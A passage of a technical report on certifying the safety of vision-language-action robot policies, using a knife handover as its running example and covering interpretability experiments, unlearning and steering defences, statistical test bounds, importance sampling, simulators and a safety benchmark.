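*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies of whole robots handle camera images directly, because images have many more dimensions and much less structure than quantities such as position and speed. Faster computers would help with the number of dimensions, but the lack of structure makes it hard to define the allowed inputs exactly, which a proof requires.

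The set of all possible images is easy to define but useless. Nearly all of it is coloured noise, and a requirement such as "stop if there is a person in the image" applies only to images that show a person. Nobody has a formula that separates those images exactly from the rest, which is why developers train neural networks to detect people.

Most competition benchmarks with images avoid this by starting from a photograph with a known label and allowing small changes to its pixels. This defines the set of allowed images exactly, but the set is tiny. In the benchmark for the small vision transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. In another benchmark, meant for indoor robots, the camera may move by a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one photograph of a gloved hand would not cover the same hand a centimetre to the left.

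With an image generator, a proof can cover a larger and more meaningful set of images, namely everything the generator can produce within stated ranges of position and lighting. The certifier then has to consider what the generator cannot produce, because the proof does not cover it. For example, a generator trained on empty roads may have no setting for a reflection in a puddle. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their generated images match simulated camera frames, but they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator with the camera it replaces.

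Instructions raise the same difficulty. One competition benchmark takes a sentence, generates paraphrases of it, converts them all to lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around them. The verifier then checks that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class. Another paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence.

For the knife, the company would have to combine all of this. The forbidden outputs are easier to specify, because the company can calculate where the blade points from the arm's geometry if it knows the knife's position in the gripper. The allowed inputs would be every image that shows an exposed blade and a person within reach, and every way of asking for the knife. An image generator could cover known knives at a known bench, but somebody would still have to show that its images include the worn handles,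 wet blades and gloved hands that will appear in real camera images.

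## Tracing unsafe behaviour to the encoder, the connector and the language model

Suppose the bench robot offers someone a knife with the blade pointing towards them during a trial. The hazard analysis listed possible causes in every part of the VLA, and the company has to experiment on the network to choose between them. Most of these experiments involve activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a given input. Researchers use three kinds of experiment, which support different conclusions about cause.

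| Experiment | Example at the bench | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare activations in safe and unsafe scenes | Record the encoder's output with the blade pointing each way | The signal differs between the scenes, but later layers may ignore the difference |
| Perturb the signal between two parts | Give the action head signals recorded with the knife the other way round | The movement depends on that signal, at least under this disturbance |
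| Change one part and hold the rest fixed | Retrain only the connector | A change there is enough to alter the behaviour, wherever the behaviour came from |

### Information the policy has but does not use

The usual way to compare activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact from them, such as which way the blade points. Even if the probe succeeds, that fact may have no effect on the robot's movement.

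Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured how large this gap can be. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. Probes accurately identified the newly named object from the policies' activations, but in simulation the four policies went for it in only 0.5% to 13% of trials. In at least 86.5%, they went for the object named in the scene's original instruction. On physical robots, two of the policies went for the new object in 4.2% and 10.8% of trials. With the original instructions, all four completed at least 98% of the same set of simulated tasks, so a policy with this fault could pass both an ordinary success test and a probe.

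Information can also become harder to recover on its way to the action head. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose action head gets the target's position only from the vision-language model. Probes recovered the position less accurately from the action head than from the vision-language model. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reports probes for 12 properties of objects in seven VLAs. On average, the probes could read every property to some extent, but they read eight of the 12 least accurately from the part of the network that forms the action. Mass and fragility were harder to read than an object's category or material. The instructions named the object, which probably helped with the category but would not help with the direction of a blade.

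Comparing activations can also miss important differences in behaviour. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) reversed directions in instructions, for example from "left" to "right". In GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, these reversals were among the changes that affected the action most, yet the overall pattern of activations stayed much the same. An assessor should therefore not accept similar activations as evidence of similar behaviour.

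### Do the activations respond to danger?

In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (October 2026) looked for signs that VLAs detect danger. They ran three policies on 1,506 computer-generated videos in which a robot causes harm in a home, for instance by starting a fire or stabbing a person. For each frame, they calculated how much the activations had changed since the previous frame, compared with the normal change before anything went wrong. This score peaked in the vision encoder and language backbone when the harm became visible, while the action head responded less.

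The image also changes a lot at that moment, because a mug shatters or flames appear. When Vo and Phung compared only frames with similar amounts of movement and visual change, the effect in the encoder and backbone shrank to about a third, so much of the apparent response to danger was a response to the changing image. The clearest exception was the backbone of GR00T N1.7, which stayed unusually active after the harm appeared, even with controls for visual change, time and type of danger.

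They then reconstructed the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simulator and recorded each policy's first movement. On the larger set of videos, all three policies mostly moved towards the danger. On the smaller set, two did, while the third, X-VLA, moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

These results do not show that danger attracts the policies, because Vo and Phung made no comparison with calm scenes and harm often happens near objects a robot would reach for anyway. Every policy also received the same vague instruction, "complete the household task", and no image from a wrist camera. The simulator could use only 981 of the 2,556 frames, which excluded most of the frames in the "human" category, the ones that matter most to a certifier. Still, the experiment does not support treating a reaction inside the encoder as evidence that the robot will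 keep away from danger.

### Cutting and swapping signals

To find out whether the robot's movement depends on a signal, researchers have to alter that signal. In activation patching, they run the network once with a correct instruction and once with a corrupted one, and save the activations from both runs. They then repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations at a single layer with those from the correct run. If the output moves back towards the right action, that layer carries information that affects the action.

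Patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, so researchers often use an estimate that takes less computation. The estimate is based on gradients, which describe how the output would respond to tiny changes. Wulff and Cangelosi found that it closely matched real patching for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. An assessor who receives a map of "important layers" should therefore ask which method produced it.

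Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used interference to settle a question that probes could not. They moved objects away from their training positions. The object's name in π0.5's instruction then drew on the part of the image showing the object's new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction can influence the action head directly through its words or indirectly through the image features, which have already absorbed the object's name. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in 200 trials.

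| Blocked route | Trials in which the arm reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Directly from the words | 64 |

The policy was therefore using the image to find the object, while the direct route pulled the arm back to a memorized location. When the objects were in their familiar places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached them in 199 of 200 trials, so tests in familiar scenes would have missed the fault. The direct route explains only part of the fault, because the arm still missed the moved object in 136 trials with that route blocked. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a related fault in which a policy chose the wrong object but correctly followed it when it was moved, which shows that the policy's vision was working and the error was in its choice of target.

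Findings about one VLA may not hold for another. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked the action's access to the words of the prompt in two policies, using four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0% on all four sets. π0.5 still completed at least 96.5% of tasks on three sets and 39% on the fourth, which has longer tasks. When they blocked access to the image instead, π0.5 completed at most 4% of tasks, while OpenVLA completed up to 44%.

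Interfering with a network can also break it without revealing where a fault lies. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that setting any single layer of X-VLA to zero reduced its success to 0%. The policy therefore needs every layer, but knowing this does little to locate a fault. For this reason, a good experiment includes a control with a meaningless disturbance of the same kind. On a physical arm, Grant and colleagues inserted signals recorded during a different task, and the arm switched to that task in 26 of 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. Inserting a random signal never had this effect, so the content of the recorded signals must have caused the switch.

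### Editing one part at a time

VLA-Forget, which Ranjan and Polyzou presented in April 2026, permanently changes parts of a trained VLA to make it unlearn an unwanted behaviour without retraining from scratch. They tested it on OpenVLA and on π0-FAST, a VLA that also outputs actions as tokens. They used data from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings, and from a simple block-pushing task to which they added written instructions.

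The method divides the examples into behaviour to forget, behaviour to keep, and a boundary set of similar-looking cases where behaviour must not change. It adds small trainable adapters to selected layers and leaves the original weights alone. It gives priority to layers that strongly affect the unwanted behaviour but have less influence on the rest. Training makes the policy worse at reproducing the unwanted actions and penalises changes to other actions. It proceeds in three stages, starting with the encoder, then the connector, then the upper layers of the backbone.

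Ranjan and Polyzou also applied the edits to single parts and pairs of parts. The table shows their results for OpenVLA on the robot recordings. A "safety violation" is an episode in which the policy does something forbidden when prompted to, such as going for the wrong object or continuing when the instruction should have stopped it.

| Edited parts | Safety violations | Task success |
|---|---|---|
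| Vision encoder | 12% | 65% |
| Connector | 15% | 75% |
| Language backbone | 8% | 74% |
| Encoder and connector | 10% | 72% |
| Encoder and backbone | 6% | 70% |
| Connector and backbone | 6% | 77% |
| All three | 5% | 78% |

The table is compatible with Ranjan and Polyzou's view that unwanted behaviour is spread across all three parts, but does not establish it. Results typically varied by one to three points between repeated runs, so the 6% for two of the pairs is indistinguishable from the 5% for the full edit, and even the 8% for the backbone alone is at the edge of that range. The tables also omit the violation rate for the unedited policy, without which the effect of each edit is unclear. Editing the connector achieved almost nothing if that rate was 16%, but every edit removed most of the violations if it was 60%.

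The strength of an edit also matters about as much as its location. Changing only the learning rate, the size of each training step, cut the full edit's violation rate from 11% to 3% but lowered task success from 80% to 62%. The standard settings edited two layers each in the encoder and connector but three or four in the backbone, so the backbone's better result may partly reflect a stronger edit.

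Even a cleaner experiment would not show where the behaviour originated. Suppose the bench robot's encoder confuses blades with handles. Training could change the backbone so that the robot never offers anyone a long grey object, which would stop it presenting blades. The edit to the backbone would have worked even though the fault was in the encoder, which would still confuse blades with handles the next time its output mattered.

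Unlearned behaviour can also return when developers quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. After the full edit, violations rose from 5% to 6% with 8-bit weights and to 8% with 4-bit weights. The one-point increase is within the variation between runs, and the three-point increase is at its edge. A cruder method, which only makes the policy worse at the unwanted actions, also started at 5% but rose to 12% with 8-bit weights and 16% with 4-bit weights. Two policies with the same violation rate after editing can therefore have very different rates once quantized, so the company has to test the version it will install on the robot.

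### Weakening dangerous concepts

A developer can alter activations while the robot is running instead of editing the policy's weights. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a dictionary of concepts such as "knife", "gasoline" and "bowl". For each concept, a language model writes about 40 instructions that mention it, and the policy processes them. The main direction in which the policy's last-layer activations vary then represents that concept. The dictionary contains around 128 such directions.

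At run time, the software represents the policy's current activations as a combination of a few dictionary entries. It multiplies the strength of each harmful concept by a danger rating and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, it weakens the eight highest-scoring harmful concepts by 60%, and the policy produces its action from the altered activations. Wen and colleagues compared this method with a written safety warning in the prompt, using simulated household tasks with added hazards.

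| Defence | OpenVLA: unsafe tasks carried out | OpenVLA: ordinary tasks completed | π0.5: unsafe tasks carried out | π0.5: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Safety prompt | 41.2% | 67.4% | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| SAFE-Dict | 7.8% | 75.8% | 9.1% | 76.9% |

Wen and colleagues also tested whether single concepts have specific effects. Weakening only the "knife" direction reduced unsafe behaviour in tasks with a knife hazard by 56.8 percentage points, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the direction influences dangerous behaviour with knives.

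Other results suggest that part of the overall benefit does not depend on correct danger ratings. Without a defence, the rate of unsafe tasks was 84.7%. It was only 8.4% when every concept, including harmless ones such as bowls, had the same danger rating, and 13.1% when the ratings were shuffled among the harmful concepts. Correct ratings mattered more for usefulness. On a separate benchmark with a different model, giving every concept the same rating reduced task success from 59.2% to 52.1%.

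Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, report a clearer control for a similar technique, although they tested it on models that output text, not on robots. In one test, harmful requests succeeded 36.3% of the time without a defence. Correcting both image and text signals reduced this to 8.7%, while corrections in random directions left it at 36.1%. Correcting only the image signals reduced it to 17.5%, and correcting only the text signals reduced it to 26.7%, so neither correction was enough by itself.

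SAFE-Dict's "knife" direction comes from sentences that mention knives, so at the workbench it would probably indicate that a knife is involved but not which way the blade points. A safe handover and a dangerous one might activate it equally, and weakening it could disrupt both. Wen and colleagues say the method does not cover perception failures or hazards missing from the dictionary. A dictionary may also be less effective in a new setting. With a vision-language model, a dictionary built from the same kind of task as the test reduced unsafe behaviour from 73.4% to 10.9%, while one built from another benchmark reduced it only to 27.6%.

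### Why component results do not add up

Suppose the company nevertheless wants to argue from the parts to the whole. It gives each part of the VLA a requirement and measures how often the part fails to meet it. If meeting all the requirements guarantees a safe action, the company can add up the failure rates, as an integrator does for the protective stop:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(encoder fails) + P(connector fails) + P(backbone fails) + P(action head fails)

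If the requirements do not guarantee a safe action, the formula needs another term:

P(unsafe) ≤ the same sum + P(unsafe although every part meets its requirement)

Testing each part separately does not measure the last term, which can be far larger than all the others combined. Assume-guarantee contracts eliminate it by proof, but only if someone can state the requirements at the interfaces.

The knife shows how this can go wrong. Imagine that the company tests the parts as follows, with invented figures:

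- From the encoder's output, a probe correctly identifies which way the blade points in 99% of images.
- From the connector's output, a similar probe is also right in 99% of images.
- When asked in words how to hand over a knife, the backbone answers "handle first" 99% of the time.
- The action head reproduces the wrist movements in the demonstrations to within two degrees 99% of the time.

The failure rates add up to 4%. But in all the demonstrations the knives lay in storage with their handles to the left, so the policy learned a single wrist movement for "bring me the utility knife". At the customer's site, half the knives lie the other way round. The robot still makes the same movement, so it offers the blade in about 50% of handovers.

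None of the four parts has failed its test. The encoder and connector preserve the direction of the blade, the backbone can state the rule, and the action head moves the wrist accurately. But nothing requires the direction of the blade to determine how the wrist turns. Such a requirement would connect the image with the movement, so it would apply to the whole policy. The example is invented, but Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with object names, and Zhang and colleagues found it with object positions.

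The company could try to test inside the network for the missing link between the knife's orientation and the wrist's rotation. It could record activations with the knife lying each way, swap them, and require the wrist to turn the other way. This is better than a probe because it checks whether the policy uses the knife's orientation. But it covers only the recorded pairs of scenes, and turning a real knife around would check the same thing with less effort.

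Tolerances at the interfaces are also hard to set, because someone has to know which errors matter to the movement. Accuracy to within 5% is reasonable for a distance in metres, but a similar tolerance can fail for a model's activations. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5 with a compressed copy that preserved more than 95% of their variation, average task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the small part that was lost distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

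Component results can also make a policy look worse than it is. On the longer LIBERO tasks, Shi and colleagues measured 93.5% success for the intact π0.5. Blocking the exchange between image and words reduced this to 0%, and blocking the action's access to the words reduced it to 39%. With both blocked, the policy completed 71.5% of the tasks, which nobody could have predicted from the two separate results.

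The choice of tasks matters just as much. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without any language input completed 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of tasks on three of the four LIBERO sets, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the full policy. Each scene in these sets has only one task, so the policy can guess the task from the picture. On the fourth set, where one scene serves several tasks, it completed 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the full policy. An assessor who saw only the first three sets might conclude that the language input hardly matters to safety.

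### Using diagnosis to direct tests and repairs

A developer could reply that diagnosing faults is valuable because it helps engineers fix them, even if it proves nothing about the whole robot. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that the two routes from the instruction conflict. Without retraining the policy, they strengthened the influence of the route through the image and removed that of the direct route while the policy was generating its actions. On a benchmark with moved objects, the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. It still failed in most trials, so the conflict was an important cause of failure but not the only one.

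For the knife, the company could first probe the encoder's output. If the probe cannot recover the blade's direction, more demonstrations may not help much, and the robot may need a camera on its wrist. If the encoder's output contains the direction but the connector's does not, the company could reasonably retrain the connector next. If the information reaches the backbone but swapping it does not change the wrist's movement, the company should add demonstrations with knives lying both ways. After any of these repairs, it has to test the complete robot again.

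Diagnosis can also help a company sort through failures from many robots. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a small network that takes averaged activations from the backbone as input at every step. It outputs a failure score and assigns the failure to one of ten types, which could help engineers group recordings to examine together. It can assign only the types its developers defined, so they would need to define one for blade-first handovers.

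Most of these methods have the same limit, since someone must suspect a fault before looking for its cause. Once the company suspects that the policy has memorised a wrist movement, it can choose much better tests. A single handover with the knife reversed would probably reveal the fault, whereas a thousand with the knife lying as it did in the demonstrations would not.

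## Testing the whole policy and counting the evidence

If the company wants to rely on the VLA to keep blades away from people but cannot prove that the VLA will do so, it can test the complete robot many times and calculate what the results support. The test conditions matter as much as the number of runs, because a policy may have memorised a single wrist movement.

### A test procedure

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a procedure for assessors who can run a policy but cannot inspect it, for example because the supplier offers it only as an online service. Adapted to the bench robot, it has five steps:

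1. Write down the operating conditions, including the tools, lighting, clothing, postures and ways of asking.
2. Draw test scenarios at random from those conditions, in the proportions expected in use.
3. Define a failure before the first run, for example "an exposed blade points at a person within reach, whether or not the tool arrives".
4. Run the scenarios with the software that customers will receive, using blunt replicas, and count every run.
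5. Calculate an upper limit on the failure rate and compare it with a limit chosen in advance.

GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the robot misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. If they counted only safety violations, a robot that gave up immediately would get a perfect score. The combined count works well for deciding whether to buy a policy, but it is too coarse for a safety claim. A robot that fails to deliver one tool in ten has a combined failure rate of at least 10%, even if it never endangers anyone. The company should therefore also report dangerous failures separately.

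The procedure starts with trials under ideal conditions to reject bad policies early. It then adds noise of various strengths to the sensor readings and actions. The combinations of noise levels at which the policy passes become its permitted operating range. Testing many combinations makes wrong passes more likely. With 100 combinations, each tested at 90% confidence, up to ten unacceptable ones could pass on average. Requiring 99.9% confidence for each keeps the chance of even one wrong pass below 10%, but takes about three times as many clean runs. Random noise doesn't reproduce the effect of a dark glove or a person kneeling behind a crate, so the assessor has to add those conditions from the hazard analysis.

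### What a clean record proves

Suppose each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5% for some value of p, a clean record would be surprising at that failure rate, and we can rule the rate out at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate we cannot rule out:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

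The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula and calculates limits of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. For the 18 collision-free runs of FEARL's shielded robot, the limit is 15.3%. The table shows how many clean episodes it takes to demonstrate lower rates, and how long one robot would take to run them at two minutes per episode.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean episodes needed | Time for one robot |
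|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 hour |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 416 days |

If some episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson method sets the limit at the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of a result this good or better. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes with no failures, about 4,740 with one, and about 6,290 with two. The usual textbook approximation is dangerous here because, when no episodes fail, it gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

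The company must not restart the count after a failure unless it has changed the policy. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 5% chance of completing a run of 2,995 without a failure. If the company attempts 20 such runs and reports only the best, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures. An assessor should ask for the record of every run, including abandoned ones.

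At six handovers an hour, one failure in 1,000 handovers is still 6,000 times the PL d upper limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing a rate below that limit takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 125 days with 1,000 robots running continuously. Corsi and colleagues also consider testing alone infeasible for systems that need 99.999% reliability ("five nines").

Car makers need even more evidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show at 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, its maker would need about 750 million kilometres of driving without a fatal accident.

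### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose the company sets up 60 arrangements of the bench and runs the policy 50 times on each. If the arrangement almost always determines the outcome, the 3,000 episodes contain little more information than 60, and the limit is 4.9% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, an episode with 1,000 control steps counts as one trial because the steps are not independent.

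*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several ways failures can cluster. A system may stay for a while in a situation it handles badly, its surroundings may become steadily more difficult, or one error may corrupt its internal state and cause the next. The paper also finds that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than one with a few. Without any failures, an assessor cannot tell whether failures would cluster, whereas a few isolated ones are evidence that they do not.

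The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. If the company retrains the VLA every 30 days, 1,000 robots can collect 720,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show a failure rate below 4.2×10⁻⁶ per hour, so no version can be shown to meet 10⁻⁶ from its own record.

The third assumption, that the tests represent actual use, is the hardest to check. Suppose the policy offers the blade in one of ten handovers to people wearing thick gloves, and never otherwise. If one test in 1,000 involves such gloves, the overall failure rate in testing is 1 in 10,000, and the policy has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. In a customer's cold store, where everyone wears thick gloves, the policy would fail in one of ten handovers, 100 times the limit the company believed it had demonstrated.

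### Counting what the company already knew

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the company knew before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference includes some of this knowledge. The assessor makes a simple statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", instead of giving a complete set of prior beliefs. The method then considers every set of prior beliefs compatible with that statement and uses the least favourable one.

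For a target of 1 in 1,000, the least favourable case puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean episodes, the confidence that the policy meets the target is:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This method reaches 95% confidence after 830 episodes instead of 2,995. An assessor who was only 50% confident at the start would need 3,270 episodes, more than the ordinary formula requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the method could make testing automated cars feasible if confidence in them is already fairly high.

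A VLA lacks the specification and code reviews that support conventional software, so it is hard to say where that initial confidence would come from. Experience with an earlier version may help, but only if retraining has not changed the relevant behaviour. Salako and Zhao find that when there is doubt about whether test outcomes are independent, too little initial confidence can make testing futile, because further successes eventually reduce confidence in the system.

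### Stopping early and searching for failures

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy can often stop testing before completing a fixed number of trials. The sequential test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence clearly favours one version. *Physical AI* reports that a test of this kind needed up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports larger reductions with scores that give partial credit, because they contain more information than a pass-or-fail result.

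Stopping early requires a test designed for it. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that evaluators who stop whenever they like, without correcting for it, will find false differences more often than their stated error rate. Comparing many versions makes this harder, since ten versions make 45 pairs. Early-stopping tests also do little to shorten a safety demonstration. They can quickly show that a policy is bad, but ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 without prior evidence still takes 2,995 episodes without a failure.

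As a policy improves, randomly chosen scenarios produce fewer failures, so finding faults takes more tests. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "curse of rarity". Its method uses a small network, trained to rank scenarios by risk, to choose which ones to run.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tests one simulated arm with a hand-written controller in two stages. The first 10,000 experiments covered a range of friction, weight, obstacles and other conditions evenly. Another 10,000 concentrated on conditions in which the arm had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The results show in detail where success turns into failure, which a company can use to set limits such as a maximum tool weight. The same controller succeeded in 33.3% of the first experiments and 63.9% of the later ones. The share of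 failures in a search therefore depends on which conditions the engineers test, so it isn't a reliable measure of the failure rate in use.

### Correcting for the search

Importance sampling turns results from deliberately difficult tests back into an estimate for normal use. Each test gets a weight, which is the scenario's probability in use divided by its probability in the test:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed tests) ÷ (number of tests)

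Suppose one handover in 1,000 at the customer's site involves thick gloves. The company runs 1,000 tests, half of them with gloves. Each test with gloves has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of the tests with gloves fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, the company would need about 10,000 handovers to see one failure.

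The upper limit improves far less than the estimate. Ordinary cases make up 99.9% of use, and the 500 clean handovers without gloves show only that the failure rate in those cases is below 0.6%. The company can therefore estimate an overall failure rate of 0.01% but cannot rule out one of about 0.6%. Importance sampling saves the most effort when there is separate evidence that failures are confined to the conditions under study.

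*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the method requires tests that can reach every scenario in which the system fails. A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from normal use, as in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. The company also has to know how often gloves appear in normal use. If the true figure is one in ten, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

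### How well simulators predict real robots

Most searches need a simulator, since nobody can run tens of thousands of dangerous scenarios on a physical robot. Researchers usually judge simulators by whether they rank several policies in the same order as physical trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 runs in three simulators and 1,115 on a physical arm. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

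| What changed in the test | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | Not tested | 0.7 |

A simulator can thus be useful for one kind of change but not for another. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the same order as the physical tests when the wording changed, but its ranking for visual changes was unrelated to the physical one. Five policies are too few for firm conclusions, because a random order reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, but a company that did this for certification would be testing a different policy from the one it sells.

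Video models are an alternative to simulators built on physics equations. Given a camera image and the robot's planned movements, such a model generates the images that should follow. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a similar model ranked eight policies using 100 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, and its ranking closely matched the one from physical trials. The agreement improved with more trials.

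The same kind of model can reveal dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into images of a workbench and let a policy act in the generated scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with physical props. Bench robot developers could look for blade-first handovers this way before putting anyone at risk.

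A search of this kind can show that a fault exists, but finding none is weak evidence of safety. The generated episodes lasted only eight seconds, contact with small objects was often unrealistic, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards bad outcomes. This finds more failures, but it also predicts failure for some movements that succeeded in reality. Some of those movements may have been risky and succeeded by luck, so engineers need to check them.

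Good agreement on rankings is not enough for a safety claim, because a simulator that showed exactly half the real injury rate for every policy would still correlate perfectly with reality. *R2S-Eval* (2026) notes that overall correlations also describe differences in behaviour poorly. These studies compare how often robots complete tasks, not how often they do something rare and dangerous.

### Combining simulated and physical trials

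Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of physical trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They repeat each physical trial in the simulator and measure the average difference:

corrected score = average simulated score + average of (physical score − simulated score) in the paired trials

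If a policy succeeds in 90% of all simulated trials, the estimate from simulation alone is 90%. But if the paired trials also show 90% success in simulation and only 80% on the physical robot, the corrected estimate is 80%. The method also gives a valid confidence interval, no matter how poor the simulator is.

The benefit of adding simulated trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than a quarter. With a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. In a third case the correlation was about zero, and the simulated trials did not help.

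These savings are useful for measuring typical performance, but an interval of 16 percentage points is far too wide for a safety function. More simulation can narrow the interval only so far, because the correction comes from the physical trials. If 60 paired trials contain no dangerous handover, dangerous handovers that the simulator fails to predict could still occur in up to 4.9% of cases, and even a million more simulated runs would not lower that figure.

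### ForesightSafety-VLA

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how safely a policy carries out ordinary tasks. Its 66 scenarios are simulated tabletop tasks with added hazards, such as hot cookware, forbidden zones near the table's edge and steps that the robot must perform in a certain order.

Throughout each episode, software calculates a margin for every relevant hazard, such as the distance to a hot surface minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive one is a warning. The cumulative safety cost rises the longer the robot stays in warning or violation and the further the margin falls. Risk exposure time counts the steps spent in either state. Each episode also falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the robot completed the task and whether it committed a violation.

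| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the success rates, which were 48% for OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, and 32% for ACT, a simpler policy that imitates demonstrations. But one in eight of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and three in eight of ACT's involved a violation. In one episode, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard.

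The type of hazard also made a large difference.

| Hazard | OpenVLA-OFT: safe success | OpenVLA-OFT: safety cost | ACT: safe success | ACT: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much force | 46% | 0.17 | 22% | 0.40 |
| Heat or electricity | 35% | 0.26 | 12% | 0.54 |
| Edges, obstacles and forbidden zones | 39% | 0.22 | 16% | 0.47 |
| The robot's two arms too close together | 44% | 0.16 | 23% | 0.34 |
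| Steps in the wrong order | 47% | 0.14 | 27% | 0.29 |

None of the five categories deals specifically with people, though an assessor could easily take Lyu and colleagues' name for the fourth, "collaborative", to mean working with them.

On ten of the scenarios, the researchers also varied the layout, the camera image and the instruction. Changing the layout reduced safety most sharply. With degraded images, the safety cost rose before the success rate collapsed, so a developer who tracked only task success would notice the danger late. Ordinary rewording of the instruction had little effect, but ambiguous, unsafe or manipulated instructions did considerable harm.

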